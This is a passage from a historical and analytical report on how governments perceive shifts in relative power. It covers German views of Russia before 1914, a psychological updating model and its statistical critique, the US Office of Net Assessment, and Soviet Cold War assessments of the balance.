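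| Date | Speaker | Russia's strength at the time | The outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908–09 | Moltke | Conditions favourable for war | Conditions unlikely to be so favourable again |
| 1912 | Moltke | Behind in reorganisation, equipment and weapons | War unavoidable, "and the sooner the better" |
| October 1913 | Kaiser Wilhelm II | No cause for worry | Not ready for war until about 1919 |
| May 1914 | Moltke | Germany "more or less a match" for its enemies | Russian armament complete in 1916 or 1917 |

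The Kaiser's confidence rested partly on a secondhand report of the Tsar's own low estimate of Russian power. He told Count Berchtold, by then the Austrian foreign minister, that Tsar Nicholas had held a war council in March 1913 and had afterwards thanked God that there would be no war, since it was impossible for six years. A German from Russia's Baltic provinces had passed on the remark. The Kaiser also expected fear of revolution to hold Russia back.

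Seven months later Moltke drew the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. The Kaiser had seen the years before Russia was ready as a period of safety, but Moltke wanted to fight before they ended. In May 1914 he told Conrad that waiting would lessen their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia in quantity. That month he also spoke to Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary. By Jagow's account, Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how he could then deal with his enemies' strength. He urged Jagow to bring about a preventive war soon, while Germany could still come through it fairly well.

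In 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also said that "the future belongs to Russia", though he named no year. He said that secret intelligence gave "a shattering picture" and that Russia was becoming an ever greater nightmare. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) argues that Bethmann feared both Russia's growing power and closer cooperation between Britain and France. These fears made him willing to back a local war in which Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia, and to risk a continental war in the hope of splitting Russia, France and Britain.

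Wohlforth wrote of a "perceived rapid decline and rise of Russia", and Tessman and colleagues date a steep rise in German estimates of Russian power to between 1910 and 1912. But they support this with 1914 quotations from Moltke and Bethmann, who were both mainly describing the power they expected Russia to have later. A single line on a graph cannot show both judgments of an official who thinks Russia is weak now but will be overwhelming in three years.

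### Vienna, London, Paris and St Petersburg

Some soldiers in Vienna were even more confident than those in Berlin. General Auffenberg, one of Austria-Hungary's most senior officers, thought his country's chances "in no way unfavorable" even if it fought Russia alone. He also believed that Germany and Austria-Hungary together would defeat Britain, France, Italy and Russia. Measures of power give little support to his first opinion. Tessman and colleagues estimate that Austria-Hungary and Italy together had only about 13% of the capabilities of the six European great powers, well below Russia's share. Auffenberg must have expected Russia to use its resources very badly or Austria-Hungary to use its own very well.

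British officers seem to have disagreed about the Russian army. In November 1908 the attaché Wyndham reported that his German colleague held an "exceedingly unfavorable opinion" of it, and his wording suggests he found that opinion extreme. Henry Wilson, who planned the dispatch of a British force to France, was dismissive of the Russians. His opinion suited his plan, since France would need British troops more if it could not rely on Russia.

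Wohlforth cites a memorandum by the French officer Laguiche among his evidence that Russian strength had risen steadily before 1904. France was Russia's ally, and if Germany attacked France first, as German planners intended, France would need a Russian offensive in the first weeks of the war. A French observer therefore had reason to care less about how many soldiers Russia could eventually assemble than about how many would reach the German border by a given day.

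Russia's leaders mostly shared the low opinion of their country's strength at the time. The war minister, Sukhomlinov, told an aide to the foreign minister that Russia would remain in "indisputable inferiority" to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917, and perhaps until 1918, even with French support. The aide reported this in memoirs published in 1973, so hindsight may have made the date more precise. Still, it is within about a year of Moltke's forecast that Russia would finish arming in 1916 or 1917. Moltke differed at least as much from Auffenberg, a general in allied Austria-Hungary, as he did from Sukhomlinov.

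This agreement makes one of the American political scientist Jack Snyder's claims harder to accept for Russia. SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I* summarises his argument that every great power saw 1914 as a favourable time to go to war. Relative power alone cannot explain this, since a shift that makes one side want to fight early should make the other want to wait. Snyder argues that worries about alliances and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations. A Russian government that expected to draw level in 1917 should have preferred to wait, unless it feared that France would be less willing to fight beside it by then.

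### What observers counted and how they projected it

When Moltke complained about "quantity," he meant the size of the army. Russia had adopted a four-year rearmament plan, the Great Program, due to finish in 1917. A plan like this gives foreign officers a target and a date, so they no longer have to infer growth from small yearly changes and can become alarmed before any additional recruits report for duty. The German navy similarly forecast an enormous increase in Russian naval strength.

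Railways determined how quickly Russia's soldiers could reach the front. German planners hoped to defeat France before Russia had fully mobilised, and every line that Russia built towards its western border, partly with French loans, left them less time to do so. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) has no component for railways or the speed of mobilisation, so a German officer could reasonably have thought that the threat was growing faster than the index later showed.

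Russia was short of money after the war with Japan, but by 1914 its finances looked strong and its economy was growing, so German leaders could not dismiss the Great Program of army expansion as unaffordable. Population also mattered because it limited how large an army each country could raise. Russia had more than twice as many people as Germany, and Germany could not remove that disadvantage by passing new army laws.

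Forecasts built on these indicators are very sensitive to the assumed rate of growth. Suppose that in 1914 Russia can bring 80 units of military strength to bear against Germany's 100, and that Germany's strength stays constant. If Russia gains four units a year, it will have 92 in 1917 and still be behind. If it gains eight, it will have 104 and be ahead. Two officers could agree about Russia's strength in 1914 but disagree about who would be stronger in 1917, and they could hardly tell from a single year's figures who was right.

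The forecasts also assumed that Russia would complete its programme on time and avoid another revolution, and that Germany would be unable to respond. The Kaiser mentioned the danger of revolution in October 1913, but Moltke's remarks in May 1914 did not. Moltke was right that Germany could not match Russia's population, but Germany was still calling up a smaller proportion of its young men than France was. The limit on the German army was thus partly political, like the limit on taxation that Austen Chamberlain had mistaken for the limit of British resources.

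### How sincere the forecasts were

Generals who want a larger army benefit when the enemy looks frightening, and German opinion had become more willing to pay for a larger army. *A Russian Assessment of German Policy, 1912-1914* (Sergeev and Ulunyan, 1999) describes how Russian military intelligence followed the German press. In 1911 and 1912 it found that only sympathetic newspapers were calling for a stronger army. By the spring of 1914 hardly any paper outside the extreme left opposed a one-time military tax. The Russian reports show that anyone in Berlin who cited fear of Russia to ask for money would have met little resistance in the press, though they do not establish that this fear had caused the change.

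However, describing the enemy as already strong helps to justify a larger budget, whereas an argument for war has to claim that the enemy can still be beaten, but not for long. Moltke made that claim to Jagow. He had also been urging an early war in 1912, before Russia adopted the Great Program, so he cannot have got the idea from the program. He did get from it a date after which Russia would be too strong to beat.

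Even so, Moltke probably believed his forecast. He made it in private, to a foreign secretary and an allied general, neither of whom could grant him a larger army. People with different interests also expected Russia to be unready for several years. The Kaiser used his own forecast to explain why he was not worried, and Sukhomlinov was describing a weakness of his own side. Sukhomlinov had a reason to stress it, since he needed money for the Russian army, but this would not explain why Moltke arrived at nearly the same year.

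Bethmann's sincerity is harder to judge because his remarks about Russia come from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt* warns that some of the surviving entries dated July and August 1914 were rewritten later, though it still considers them important evidence of what the chancellor intended. After Germany's defeat, Riezler had an obvious motive to present the decisions of July as the result of fear rather than ambition. Jarausch also works from the diary, so his account cannot independently confirm it. The evidence for Moltke's fear of Russia's future does not depend on Riezler.

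## Why estimates change slowly

German opinion of the existing Russian army fell abruptly after the defeat of 1905 and then hardly changed for nine years. Estimates of relative power often follow this pattern of sudden changes separated by long periods of little movement. An estimate can stay the same while power shifts for four reasons: figures arrive late or never, departments each see only part of the change, people stay too close to the old estimate, and analysts are sensibly cautious about unreliable evidence. Historians who find a long perception lag need to know which of these caused it, because caution may not be a mistake.

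### Four causes of perception lag

Estimates change slowly partly because governments get some statistics late and others not at all. State A, the declining country in the two-state example, lost about 0.44 of a percentage point a year. If its ministers always work from statistics that are three years old, their estimate will be about 1.3 points too high, and the error will stay about that size however long the decline lasts. Late statistics can therefore explain a lag of a few years, but hardly one of twenty. Missing statistics can do more harm. Balfour had no figure for how fast Russia could lay track towards India, and waiting would not have produced one.

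Even when all the figures exist, the officials who hold them may not compare them. In 1903 separate British departments tracked trade, money, ships and soldiers, and each could dismiss a small loss in its own field as a bad year. Suppose four departments each find that the country has slipped by 1.5 points, and each knows its figures are typically wrong by about a point. No single finding is strong evidence of decline. But if the errors are independent, the average of the four is typically wrong by only half a point, a third of the measured fall. Someone who saw all four reports would therefore have good reason to believe the country was declining.

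Information also changes on its way to ministers. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how officials pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them, which they called uncertainty absorption. A minister who reads that the fleet meets the two-power standard cannot tell how narrowly it does so. *The foreign policy of a declining power*, McKeown's 1991 review essay, cites their book and describes an estimate that became a rule. After the First World War, the British Treasury made the armed services plan on the assumption that no large war would occur within ten years. According to the historian John Ferris, whose work the essay discusses, officials did not at first understand the ten years as restarting each year. The rule began to affect budgets significantly only when the cabinet let the Treasury interpret it that way. From then on, a large war was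 always assumed to be at least ten years away, and anyone who wanted to change the assumption had to overcome the Treasury's opposition as well as supply evidence.

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have already considered. In a typical psychology experiment, researchers suggest a value before asking for an estimate, and the answers shift towards that value even when it is implausible or irrelevant. Tessman and colleagues, who review this research, explain that people seem to test the suggested value, find it wrong and adjust it only until it reaches the near edge of the plausible range. If a minister believes that his country has 30% of the great powers' capabilities, and the evidence would support anything from 22% to 28%, he will settle on about 28%.

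Expertise does not remove the effect, which researchers have also found among estate agents and experienced judges. But an experimental subject usually answers alone, within minutes and with little at stake, while a minister has staff, opponents and years to change his mind. Direct evidence about political beliefs is limited. When Friedberg questioned whether leaders adjust continuously, he relied partly on work by Karl Deutsch and Richard Merritt on the stability of public opinion. He also used Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's finding that decision-makers' background images of other countries change little, if at all, during a crisis. *The foreign policy of a declining power* replies that Deutsch and Merritt did not consider their evidence definitive, and that a belief that survives a crisis may still change a great deal over a longer period.

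Reasonable caution can look the same as anchoring in the archives, because in both cases officials move their estimate only part of the way towards a new figure. If the figures became more reliable, a cautious official would move further towards them, while an anchored one would move no further than before.

### The Perceptions of Power model

Tessman and colleagues turned the psychological research into equations and used them to estimate how German leaders saw the six European great powers from 1871 to 1914. They started from each state's measured share of the six powers' capabilities, using the components of CINC. In an ordinary year, they assumed, leaders combine this figure with what they believed the year before:

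new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × current measured share.

Here *w* is the updating weight, the fraction of the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate that leaders add to their estimate. At *w* = 1 they would accept the new figure completely, and at *w* = 0 they would ignore it. The model gives *w* four settings:

- 0.5 when their own country has gained;
- 0.1 when their own country has lost;
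- 0.1 when another country has lost;
- 0.02 when another country has gained.

A country has "gained" if its measured share is higher than the leaders' old estimate of it, whatever its share was the year before.

The research suggests the order of these weights but not their size. It indicates that people accept good news about themselves more readily than bad, and that they think and know more about themselves than about others. The weight of 0.5 comes from taking literally a remark by the psychologist Lola Lopes that adjustment is "qualitatively equivalent to averaging". The other weights come from assuming that welcome news counts five times as much as unwelcome news, and that leaders revise their view of other countries much more slowly than their view of their own.

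Suppose a country's share of power falls evenly from 30% to 25% over ten years while a rival's rises evenly from 20% to 25%, and the first country's leaders start with correct estimates of both. In the first year, their own share drops by half a percentage point, but they notice only a tenth of the drop and estimate their share at 29.95%. The rival's share rises by half a point, but they notice only a fiftieth of the rise and estimate the rival's share at 20.01%.

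| Year | Own share, measured | Own share, perceived | Rival's share, measured | Rival's share, perceived | Perceived lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 27.5% | 29.3% | 22.5% | 20.1% | 9.2 points |
| 10 | 25.0% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 20.5% | 7.4 points |

When the two countries are actually equal, the leaders still believe they are 7.4 points ahead. If both trends continued, they would first see the rival as stronger in the twenty-fourth year, when their own measured share would be 18% and the rival's 32%. The two perceived shares in year ten add up to only 48.4%, although the two countries still hold half of the total. The equations don't require the perceived shares of all the powers to add up to 100%, so the leaders' estimates leave some of the total power unaccounted for.

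A reassessment removes the whole error in one year. It amounts to setting *w* to 1, so that the leaders discard their old estimate and adopt the current measured share. In the example they would need to reassess both countries. If they reassessed only the rival, they would put it at 25% but still credit themselves with 27.9%. The model triggers a reassessment in the year after one of these events:

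- a change of regime, which means a change of at least three points in a single year on the Polity scale, a rating of political systems from −10 for entrenched autocracy to 10 for stable democracy;
- for a foreign state, a war against another major power or one that costs that state more than 5,000 battle deaths;
- for the leaders' own state, any dispute in which it and another state both use armed force.

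A separate rule applies when a state unexpectedly loses such a war to an opponent with smaller forces and a smaller military budget. For the next four years, observers scale down the loser's current military spending and personnel by the ratio of the winner's wartime peak to the loser's. Suppose the winner's army peaked at 600,000 soldiers and the loser's at 1.2 million, and the loser keeps a million after the war. Observers credit it with only 500,000 for four years. They give its actual numbers a weight of one sixth in the fifth year, for an estimate of about 583,000, and one half in the sixth, for 750,000. In the seventh year they credit it with the full million. The rule affects only two of the six components, so observers still judge the loser's population and industry by the latest figures.

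### How well the model fits the German documents

Measured shares put Germany level with Britain in about 1903–1904, but the model puts perceived parity seven to eight years later. Both series show Russia's wartime peak, but only the model then shows a deep trough and a steep recovery around 1911. Tessman and colleagues used statements about British and Russian power in the German documents to judge which series came closer to what German leaders believed. They coded 41 of the 52 statements on Britain as supporting the model and 7 as ambiguous, leaving 4 against it. They coded 13 of the 18 statements on Russia as supporting it and 3 as ambiguous, leaving 2 against it.

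In late 1904 Bülow wrote that England was so superior at sea that no thinking person could mention a German attack on it. In 1908 he added that England's much greater wealth meant Germany could not compete in dreadnoughts, and that the gap in fighting ships would stay about the same for a long time. Germans did notice that Britain was losing ground. One diplomat, Count Bernstorff, thought the British had already peaked and that Germany gained from every hour a struggle was postponed. As the model would lead us to expect, he saw which way power was moving but did not believe that Germany had caught up.

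But most of these remarks concern fleets, and CINC does not count ships. Germany could have matched Britain in total capabilities while having a much weaker navy. Bülow may have judged the naval balance correctly, in which case his letter is not evidence of a lag. The authors also argue that if German leaders had believed in parity in 1904, they would have called for war more aggressively. This infers their beliefs from their policy, but leaders who thought the two countries equal could still have had good reasons to avoid war. As evidence that German opinion was changing by 1912, the authors cite a note in which the Kaiser said he would buy or take colonies without England, but this may only have been bluster.

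All the statements come from Edgar Dugdale's English selection, and his choice of documents may have affected the counts. The three researchers coded the statements themselves, knowing which result would support their model. All three coded one volume to make sure they applied the same standards, but they do not say how often they agreed.

The comparison is also a weak test of the model. A series that repeated the measured shares eight years late would fit the statements on Britain about as well, and a model with the same weight for good and bad news might too. The documents are therefore evidence of a delay, but provide little evidence for the particular weights. They hardly test the weight of 0.02 for other countries' gains, because Britain was losing ground in these years and the defeat rule determines much of the model's estimate of Russia.

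That rule also fixes the date of Russia's recovery. The war ended in 1905, so observers in the model discount Russian forces fully until 1909, partly in 1910 and 1911, and not at all from 1912. Their estimate of Russia would have risen steeply at about that time even if Russia had added no soldiers. The period of four years plus two is not derived from any evidence, so the timing of the recovery cannot count as an independent success.

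The date at which German leaders in the model see parity with Britain depends on a similar choice of events. Only Gladstone's election victory in 1880 makes them reassess Britain. The Boer War is not counted, although Germany's own small military actions in Samoa and China make them reassess Germany. If the Boer War were included, in about 1903 they would adopt Britain's measured share at that time, and they would see parity soon after it appears in the CINC data.

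The paper acknowledges that its weights are partly subjective. It reports that the scores hold up under very different weightings and presents two such tests in an appendix. The general shape of the curves may well survive a change in weights, but the delay before perceived parity should be more sensitive. If Germany gains as fast as Britain loses, a weight of 0.1 for British losses produces a delay of roughly five years, and a weight of 0.2 halves it.

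### Whether slow updating is a mistake

Tessman and colleagues treat slow adjustment as a bias, but someone applying Bayes' rule to unreliable figures also adjusts slowly, and McKeown denies that case studies can distinguish bias from sound reasoning. *The foreign policy of a declining power* accepts that a well-designed experiment can, and cites the psychologist Ward Edwards on people's conservatism in handling information. An experimenter might fill one bag with 70 red and 30 blue counters, and another with 30 red and 70 blue. He picks a bag at random, draws twelve counters, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is holding the mostly red bag is about 97%, so a subject who says 75% has adjusted too little. Historians can't do this calculation for a German official in 1908, because no one knows how accurate he had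 reason to think his figures were.

We can, however, work out how inaccurate the figures would have to be for the model's weights to be right. The following derivation is this report's own and applies a standard statistical filter. It assumes that a state's true share follows a random walk, meaning that it moves up or down each year by an unpredictable amount. The variance (the average squared size) of that yearly change is *q*, and the variance of the error in each year's measurement is *r*. Leaders want the weight that minimizes the average squared error of their estimate.

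1. Let *P* be the variance of the error in the old estimate just before a new figure arrives. The best weight is *w* = *P*/(*P* + *r*), so leaders should rely more on the new figure when their old estimate is doubtful or the figure is accurate.
2. Once they have used the new figure, the variance of the remaining error is (1 − *w*)*P*, which equals *wr*.
3. Before the next figure arrives, the true share moves again and adds *q* to the variance.
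4. After enough years the uncertainty settles at a constant level, so that *wr* + *q* = *P*.

Because *P* also equals *wr*/(1 − *w*), the best weight satisfies

*w*²/(1 − *w*) = *q*/*r*.

| Updating weight | Measurement error variance needed, as a multiple of the variance of true change | Typical error needed if the share really moves by about 0.3 of a point a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 points |
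| 0.1 | 90 | 2.8 points |
| 0.02 | 2,450 | 15 points |

A weight of 0.1 is therefore easy to defend, because officials in 1900 pieced together their view of relative power from trade returns, ship counts and attachés' reports, and could well have been wrong by three points in any one year. A weight of 0.02 is much harder to justify, because it implies that leaders' figures were typically wrong by 15 points. Leaders with such poor figures could barely have told a country with 20% of the total from one with 35%.

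Governments may reasonably give less weight to figures on other countries than to figures on their own, because they know their own steel output better than a rival's. But the best weight is the same for good and bad news, because both come from the same statistics, with the same errors. Weighting good and bad news differently also misleads leaders when nothing is changing. Suppose two countries each hold 25%, and every year the figure for each is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. With the model's weights, leaders will on average put their own country at about 25.7% and the other at 24.3%. More years of data will not correct this false lead of 1.3 points.

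A minister could justify discounting generals' reports of a rival's growth because generals want larger budgets, but that reason would not apply to trade figures from officials who have nothing to gain. Historians can look for such uneven treatment of evidence without knowing how accurate officials thought their figures were. If officials trusted a series when the news was good and doubted it when the news was bad, caution does not explain the difference. McKeown's objection concerns the speed of updating and applies much less to this test.

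The random walk is also a generous assumption, because a long decline is a trend. With a constant weight *w*, an estimate eventually trails a steady trend by (1 − *w*)/*w* years, which is one year for a weight of 0.5, nine years for 0.1 and forty-nine for 0.02. An attentive official should notice the lag, because if his estimates were sound, ten figures in a row would fall below them only about once in a thousand times. After such a run he should infer a trend and allow for it.

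The right weight for new evidence also rises when power is shifting faster. Between 1934 and 1938, Germany increased its military spending by 470%, Britain by 250% and France by 41%, according to figures in *The foreign policy of a declining power*. A weight that suited the 1920s would have been far too low for the mid-1930s.

The same reasoning can justify sudden reassessments. Leaders can judge some parts of a state's power far more accurately from a war than from annual statistics, so they may be right to give the war a weight close to 1. Elections are less informative about power. Foreigners could learn something about British policy from Gladstone's victory in 1880, but it was not evidence about British steel, and it is hard to see why it should have led German leaders to revise their estimate of British capabilities.

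### Net assessment as a remedy

In *The Weary Titan*, Friedberg recommended an organisational remedy called net assessment, in which a government compares its capabilities with its adversaries' and explicitly estimates how far those adversaries could reduce its own. A count of 40 battleships is not a net assessment, because it leaves out how many of them an enemy could sink or keep in port. Balfour's estimate of the Russian threat to India came close to a net assessment.

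An office that does this work can combine the separate findings of several departments, whose errors will partly cancel out. It cannot supply figures that no one has collected, and it may become attached to its old estimates. It also needs readers willing to act on what it finds.

The United States has had such an office for half a century. Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed in 1973 to set up the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, according to the Washington research institute CNAS (2025). They wanted the defence secretary to have independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including trends and each side's advantages and weaknesses. The founding director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until January 2015. His forty-two years in charge gave the office a long institutional memory, though they could also have preserved his assumptions.

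The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year. The New York Times (2025) describes its work as high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do and that sometimes brought the military no tangible or immediate results. The newspaper quotes Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, who recalled that some of the office's studies went to only one or two readers. Such secrecy lets analysts be frank with a minister, but studies with so few readers do little to change the estimates of everyone else who works for him.

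On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. His memo, which Breaking Defense (2025) obtained, moved its civilian staff to other posts, sent its military staff back to their services and cancelled related contracts. It also called for a plan to rebuild the office within thirty days. The Pentagon also mentioned rebuilding in its public statement, which Small Wars Journal (2025) reproduced.

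The office's current status is unclear. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*, the closure was temporary and Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget. The entry cites a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025, whose headline describes the office as restored and downgraded by Hegseth. But in April 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) placed Net Assessment among "Former and Disestablished Positions" in its list of key officials. Both accounts may be accurate if a smaller office survives without the senior post that Marshall held.

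The National Intelligence Council, which combines the judgements of the American intelligence agencies, has shrunk as well. About twenty of its staff had left or lost their posts by the summer of 2026, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. The Council studies foreign countries and does not compare them with American forces, so it could not have replaced the Office of Net Assessment. But it was one of the main sources of the sound estimates of the other side that a net assessment needs.

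## Soviet judgements of power during the Cold War

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment spent its first eighteen years mainly comparing American and Soviet forces. Soviet leaders made the same comparison, but as part of a broader judgement, which they called the "correlation of forces" between socialism and capitalism. It took in:

- military strength, including nuclear weapons;
- economic output and growth;
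- political movements, such as communist parties in the West and anti-colonial movements in Asia and Africa;
- the expected direction of history, which Marxist-Leninist theory said led from capitalism to socialism.

The Soviet concept of the "correlation of forces" covered classes and movements within states as well as the states themselves. Western officials who spoke of the balance of power were usually comparing states. In the Soviet view, a general strike in Italy or a revolution in Ethiopia could shift the correlation in Moscow's favour without raising Soviet output.

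Unlike CINC, the correlation of forces had no fixed weights, so two officials could agree on every figure but disagree about which side was gaining, and neither could prove the other wrong. Suppose that over ten years the socialist side's share of the world's military strength rises from 45% to 50% and its share of political support from 40% to 45%, while its share of output falls from 35% to 33%. An official who weights all three equally would find that the socialist side's overall share has risen from 40% to 42.7%. An official who gives output a weight of 80% and the others 10% each would find that it has fallen from 36.5% to 35.9%.

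The belief that history favoured socialism affected how Soviet officials read measurements of power. Anyone who is sure that the long trend is upward will take even several bad years for an interruption. The party also justified its rule by claiming to lead the winning side, so an official who reported a lasting decline was questioning that justification. Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, argues that the doctrine was easy to believe for a long time because the Soviet Union did compete. It was poorer and less efficient than the United States, but for three decades it fielded first-class armed forces, held an alliance together and kept the Western allies mostly on the defensive.

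### How Moscow and Washington saw the balance

Wohlforth's *The Elusive Balance* (1993) follows Soviet and American perceptions of power from 1945 to 1989. One of its main claims is that the two sides drew different conclusions from the same events about status, meaning the rank and rights that other states concede to a country. Since power has no agreed measure, each government could sincerely choose the indicators that supported its own claim to a larger say, and resent the other for rejecting that claim.

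By 1945 the Soviet army had done most of the fighting against Germany and occupied half of Europe, but the war had killed some 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the western part of the country. The United States had the atomic bomb and close to half of the world's manufacturing. Soviet leaders thought their victory had earned them an equal voice in settling the peace, and they expected a new slump to weaken capitalism. American leaders thought their country was much stronger overall, but they worried about how many divisions the Soviets had in Europe and how strong the French and Italian communist parties were. News of the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China made them more anxious in the autumn of 1949. In April 1950 NSC 68, an American policy paper, named 1954 as the year by which Soviet bombs would put the United States in serious danger. After North Korea attacked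 the South that June, the United States roughly tripled its military spending.

Soviet confidence was highest in the late 1950s. The economy had been growing fast, and in 1957 Soviet engineers tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, promised that Soviet output per head would overtake America's by 1970. A Moscow Times (2025) review of Sergey Radchenko's history of Soviet foreign policy describes nuclear weapons as Khrushchev's shortcut to superpower status for an economically backward country. He reasoned that if American cities were now within range, Washington should negotiate with him over Berlin as an equal.

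Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on this "missile gap". But in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to reach the United States, far fewer than it had forecast. The estimate fell within months, without a war or a change of regime, because satellites had photographed what the Soviet Union kept secret. American officials now saw a weaker state making demands, and in October they announced publicly that their own forces were well ahead. Khrushchev still wanted the concessions that he thought Soviet achievements deserved, and a year later he was putting missiles in Cuba.

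By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, took the arms agreements of 1972 as proof that a changed correlation of forces had obliged Washington to accept the Soviet Union as an equal. The American defeat in Vietnam, the oil crisis of 1973 and new left-wing governments in Africa seemed to confirm this change. Brezhnev imagined that the two countries could "run the world" together, a phrase quoted in *Book Review Roundtable The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower*. Radchenko explains in ChinaTalk's *The Soviets' Bid for Global Power* that Moscow welcomed praise from Mongolia but valued American recognition more, because only another superpower could confirm that the Soviet Union was one.

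American governments also accepted nuclear parity, but most American officials regarded it as equality in one kind of weapon and hoped it would make Moscow more cautious elsewhere. When Soviet arms and Cuban troops arrived in Angola and Ethiopia, Moscow believed it was exercising an equal power's right to support its friends, as the United States did. Washington saw the same operations as a breach of the bargain.

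At the start of the 1980s, Brezhnev and the incoming US president, Ronald Reagan, agreed for once about the balance of power: both thought it favoured Moscow, according to *Red Star Rising*, a chapter in a history of the period. During his campaign, Reagan had pointed to the hostages in Iran, the growing Soviet arsenal and Soviet activity in Afghanistan and Latin America. On 20 January 1981 Stansfield Turner, the outgoing head of the CIA, tried to convince Reagan that his beliefs about Soviet superiority were mostly wrong, but Reagan ignored him.

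Yet the historian Mark Kramer found that the transcripts of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, for 1980 to 1982 were full of apprehensive remarks about the country's declining relative power, and that those for the next two years contained similar remarks. The two accounts differ partly because they describe different things. The Soviet Union had as many missiles and divisions as ever, but it was becoming less able to pay for the next generation of them. Reagan was similarly pessimistic about America's existing forces, but Wohlforth reports that documents and memoirs from the Reagan and Bush administrations consistently show confidence in America's greater potential and a belief that power was shifting toward the United States as the decade went on. In 1914, Moltke had also distinguished between Russia's existing forces and its potential.

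### Reading beliefs from statements

Soviet leaders' public statements are not always reliable evidence of how they perceived the balance of power. In 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, while his scientists were rushing to build one. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. Speakers at every party congress said that the correlation of forces was moving towards socialism, and they would have said so even if they had privately stopped believing it.

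Western analysts have gone wrong before by relying on published Soviet writings. Nathan Leites, in *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, assumed that the writings of Lenin and Stalin could be used to predict what Soviet leaders would do. Engelsberg Ideas' *The true sources of Soviet conduct* calls the book useless as an explanation of how the government behaved. Wohlforth also had to rely heavily on what Soviet leaders and experts published about the later Cold War, because few internal Soviet records from those years were open when his book appeared in 1993.

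Soviet officials had strong reasons to exaggerate their country's strength and hardly any to exaggerate its weakness, so their public admissions of weakness are good evidence of what they believed. Changes in tone are also informative if the pressure to exaggerate stays constant. Historians can now compare public statements from the 1980s with internal records, and Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, found that Soviet leaders were much more alarmed in private than they acknowledged. Someone who read only the speeches from that decade would therefore think Soviet leaders recognized the decline later than they did. Khrushchev's views are harder to judge from his speeches, because he would have said the same things whether he was bluffing or overconfident.

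### What the growth statistics hid

Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960. There are three main sets of estimates. The Soviet statistical office published figures for net material product, which leaves out most services. The CIA reworked Soviet data into gross national product, the Western measure. Grigory Khanin, an economist in Novosibirsk, made his own estimates of net material product and published them in the party journal *Kommunist* in 1988. Rounded to the nearest point, the yearly rates that economists usually cite are these:

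| Period | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| 1966–70 | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| 1971–75 | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| 1976–80 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 1981–85 | 3–4% | 2% | under 1% |

The official growth rates were too high largely because of hidden inflation. The state set prices, but a factory could stop making a lathe that sold for 100 roubles, change a few parts and sell the "new" model for 110. If it made as many lathes as before, the statisticians recorded 10% growth, although the lathe might be only 2% better. This was an easy way for managers to meet their targets, which were set in roubles. Khanin avoided this problem by using physical quantities such as fuel, freight and materials. In a 1987 article, he and the journalist Vasily Selyunin argued that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, compared with more than eightyfold in the official figures.

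Soviet leaders could have seen the slowdown in their own official statistics, which exaggerated growth but showed it falling by more points than the CIA's estimates did. Brooks and Wohlforth note that anyone extrapolating from the official data would have been gloomier about the trend than someone relying on Western figures. In the table, the official rate stays about three or four points above Khanin's throughout, so the exaggeration concealed how fast the economy was growing without hiding the slowdown.

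The exaggeration mattered because it distorted the comparison with the United States. The CIA estimated that the American economy grew roughly 3% a year in the decade before 1985, about one percentage point faster than the Soviet economy. An official Soviet rate of 3% or 4% made it look as if the Soviet Union was keeping pace, or even still catching up. To see the relative decline, Soviet officials had to know that their own growth figures were inflated and by roughly how much. Some did know. Vadim Medvedev, a Politburo member under Gorbachev, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed that industrial growth had stopped at the beginning of the 1980s and that real incomes had fallen.

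Even good figures would have shown only a gradual shift. The CIA later estimated that Soviet output had peaked in 1970 at 57% of American output, and many economists, including some of the agency's own, thought this was far too high. A country that starts at 57% of its rival's output and grows one percentage point a year more slowly will be at about 52% after ten years.

Soviet planning also encouraged comparison with the country's own past. The annual reports measured output against the previous year, the plan, or 1940 and 1913, and by all of these measures the economy kept growing. The reports counted steel and cement, of which the Soviet Union by then made more than any other country, but gave little idea of quality or of industries that barely existed in the Soviet Union. In 1987 Soviet factories produced 51,000 personal computers, while American factories produced about 8.7 million.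 The government also withheld other signs of trouble, and stopped publishing infant mortality rates after they began to rise in the 1970s.

The Soviet Union kept its military spending especially secret. For years the published defence budget was around 20 billion roubles or less. Western estimates put the true burden in the early 1980s at 15% to 20% of national output, at least four times the American share. Foreigners also struggled to measure it. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of defence's share of Soviet output, from 6–8% to 11–13%, after learning that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than it had assumed. This meant that Soviet forces were as strong as the CIA had believed but the economy behind them was weaker, which a count of weapons would not have shown.

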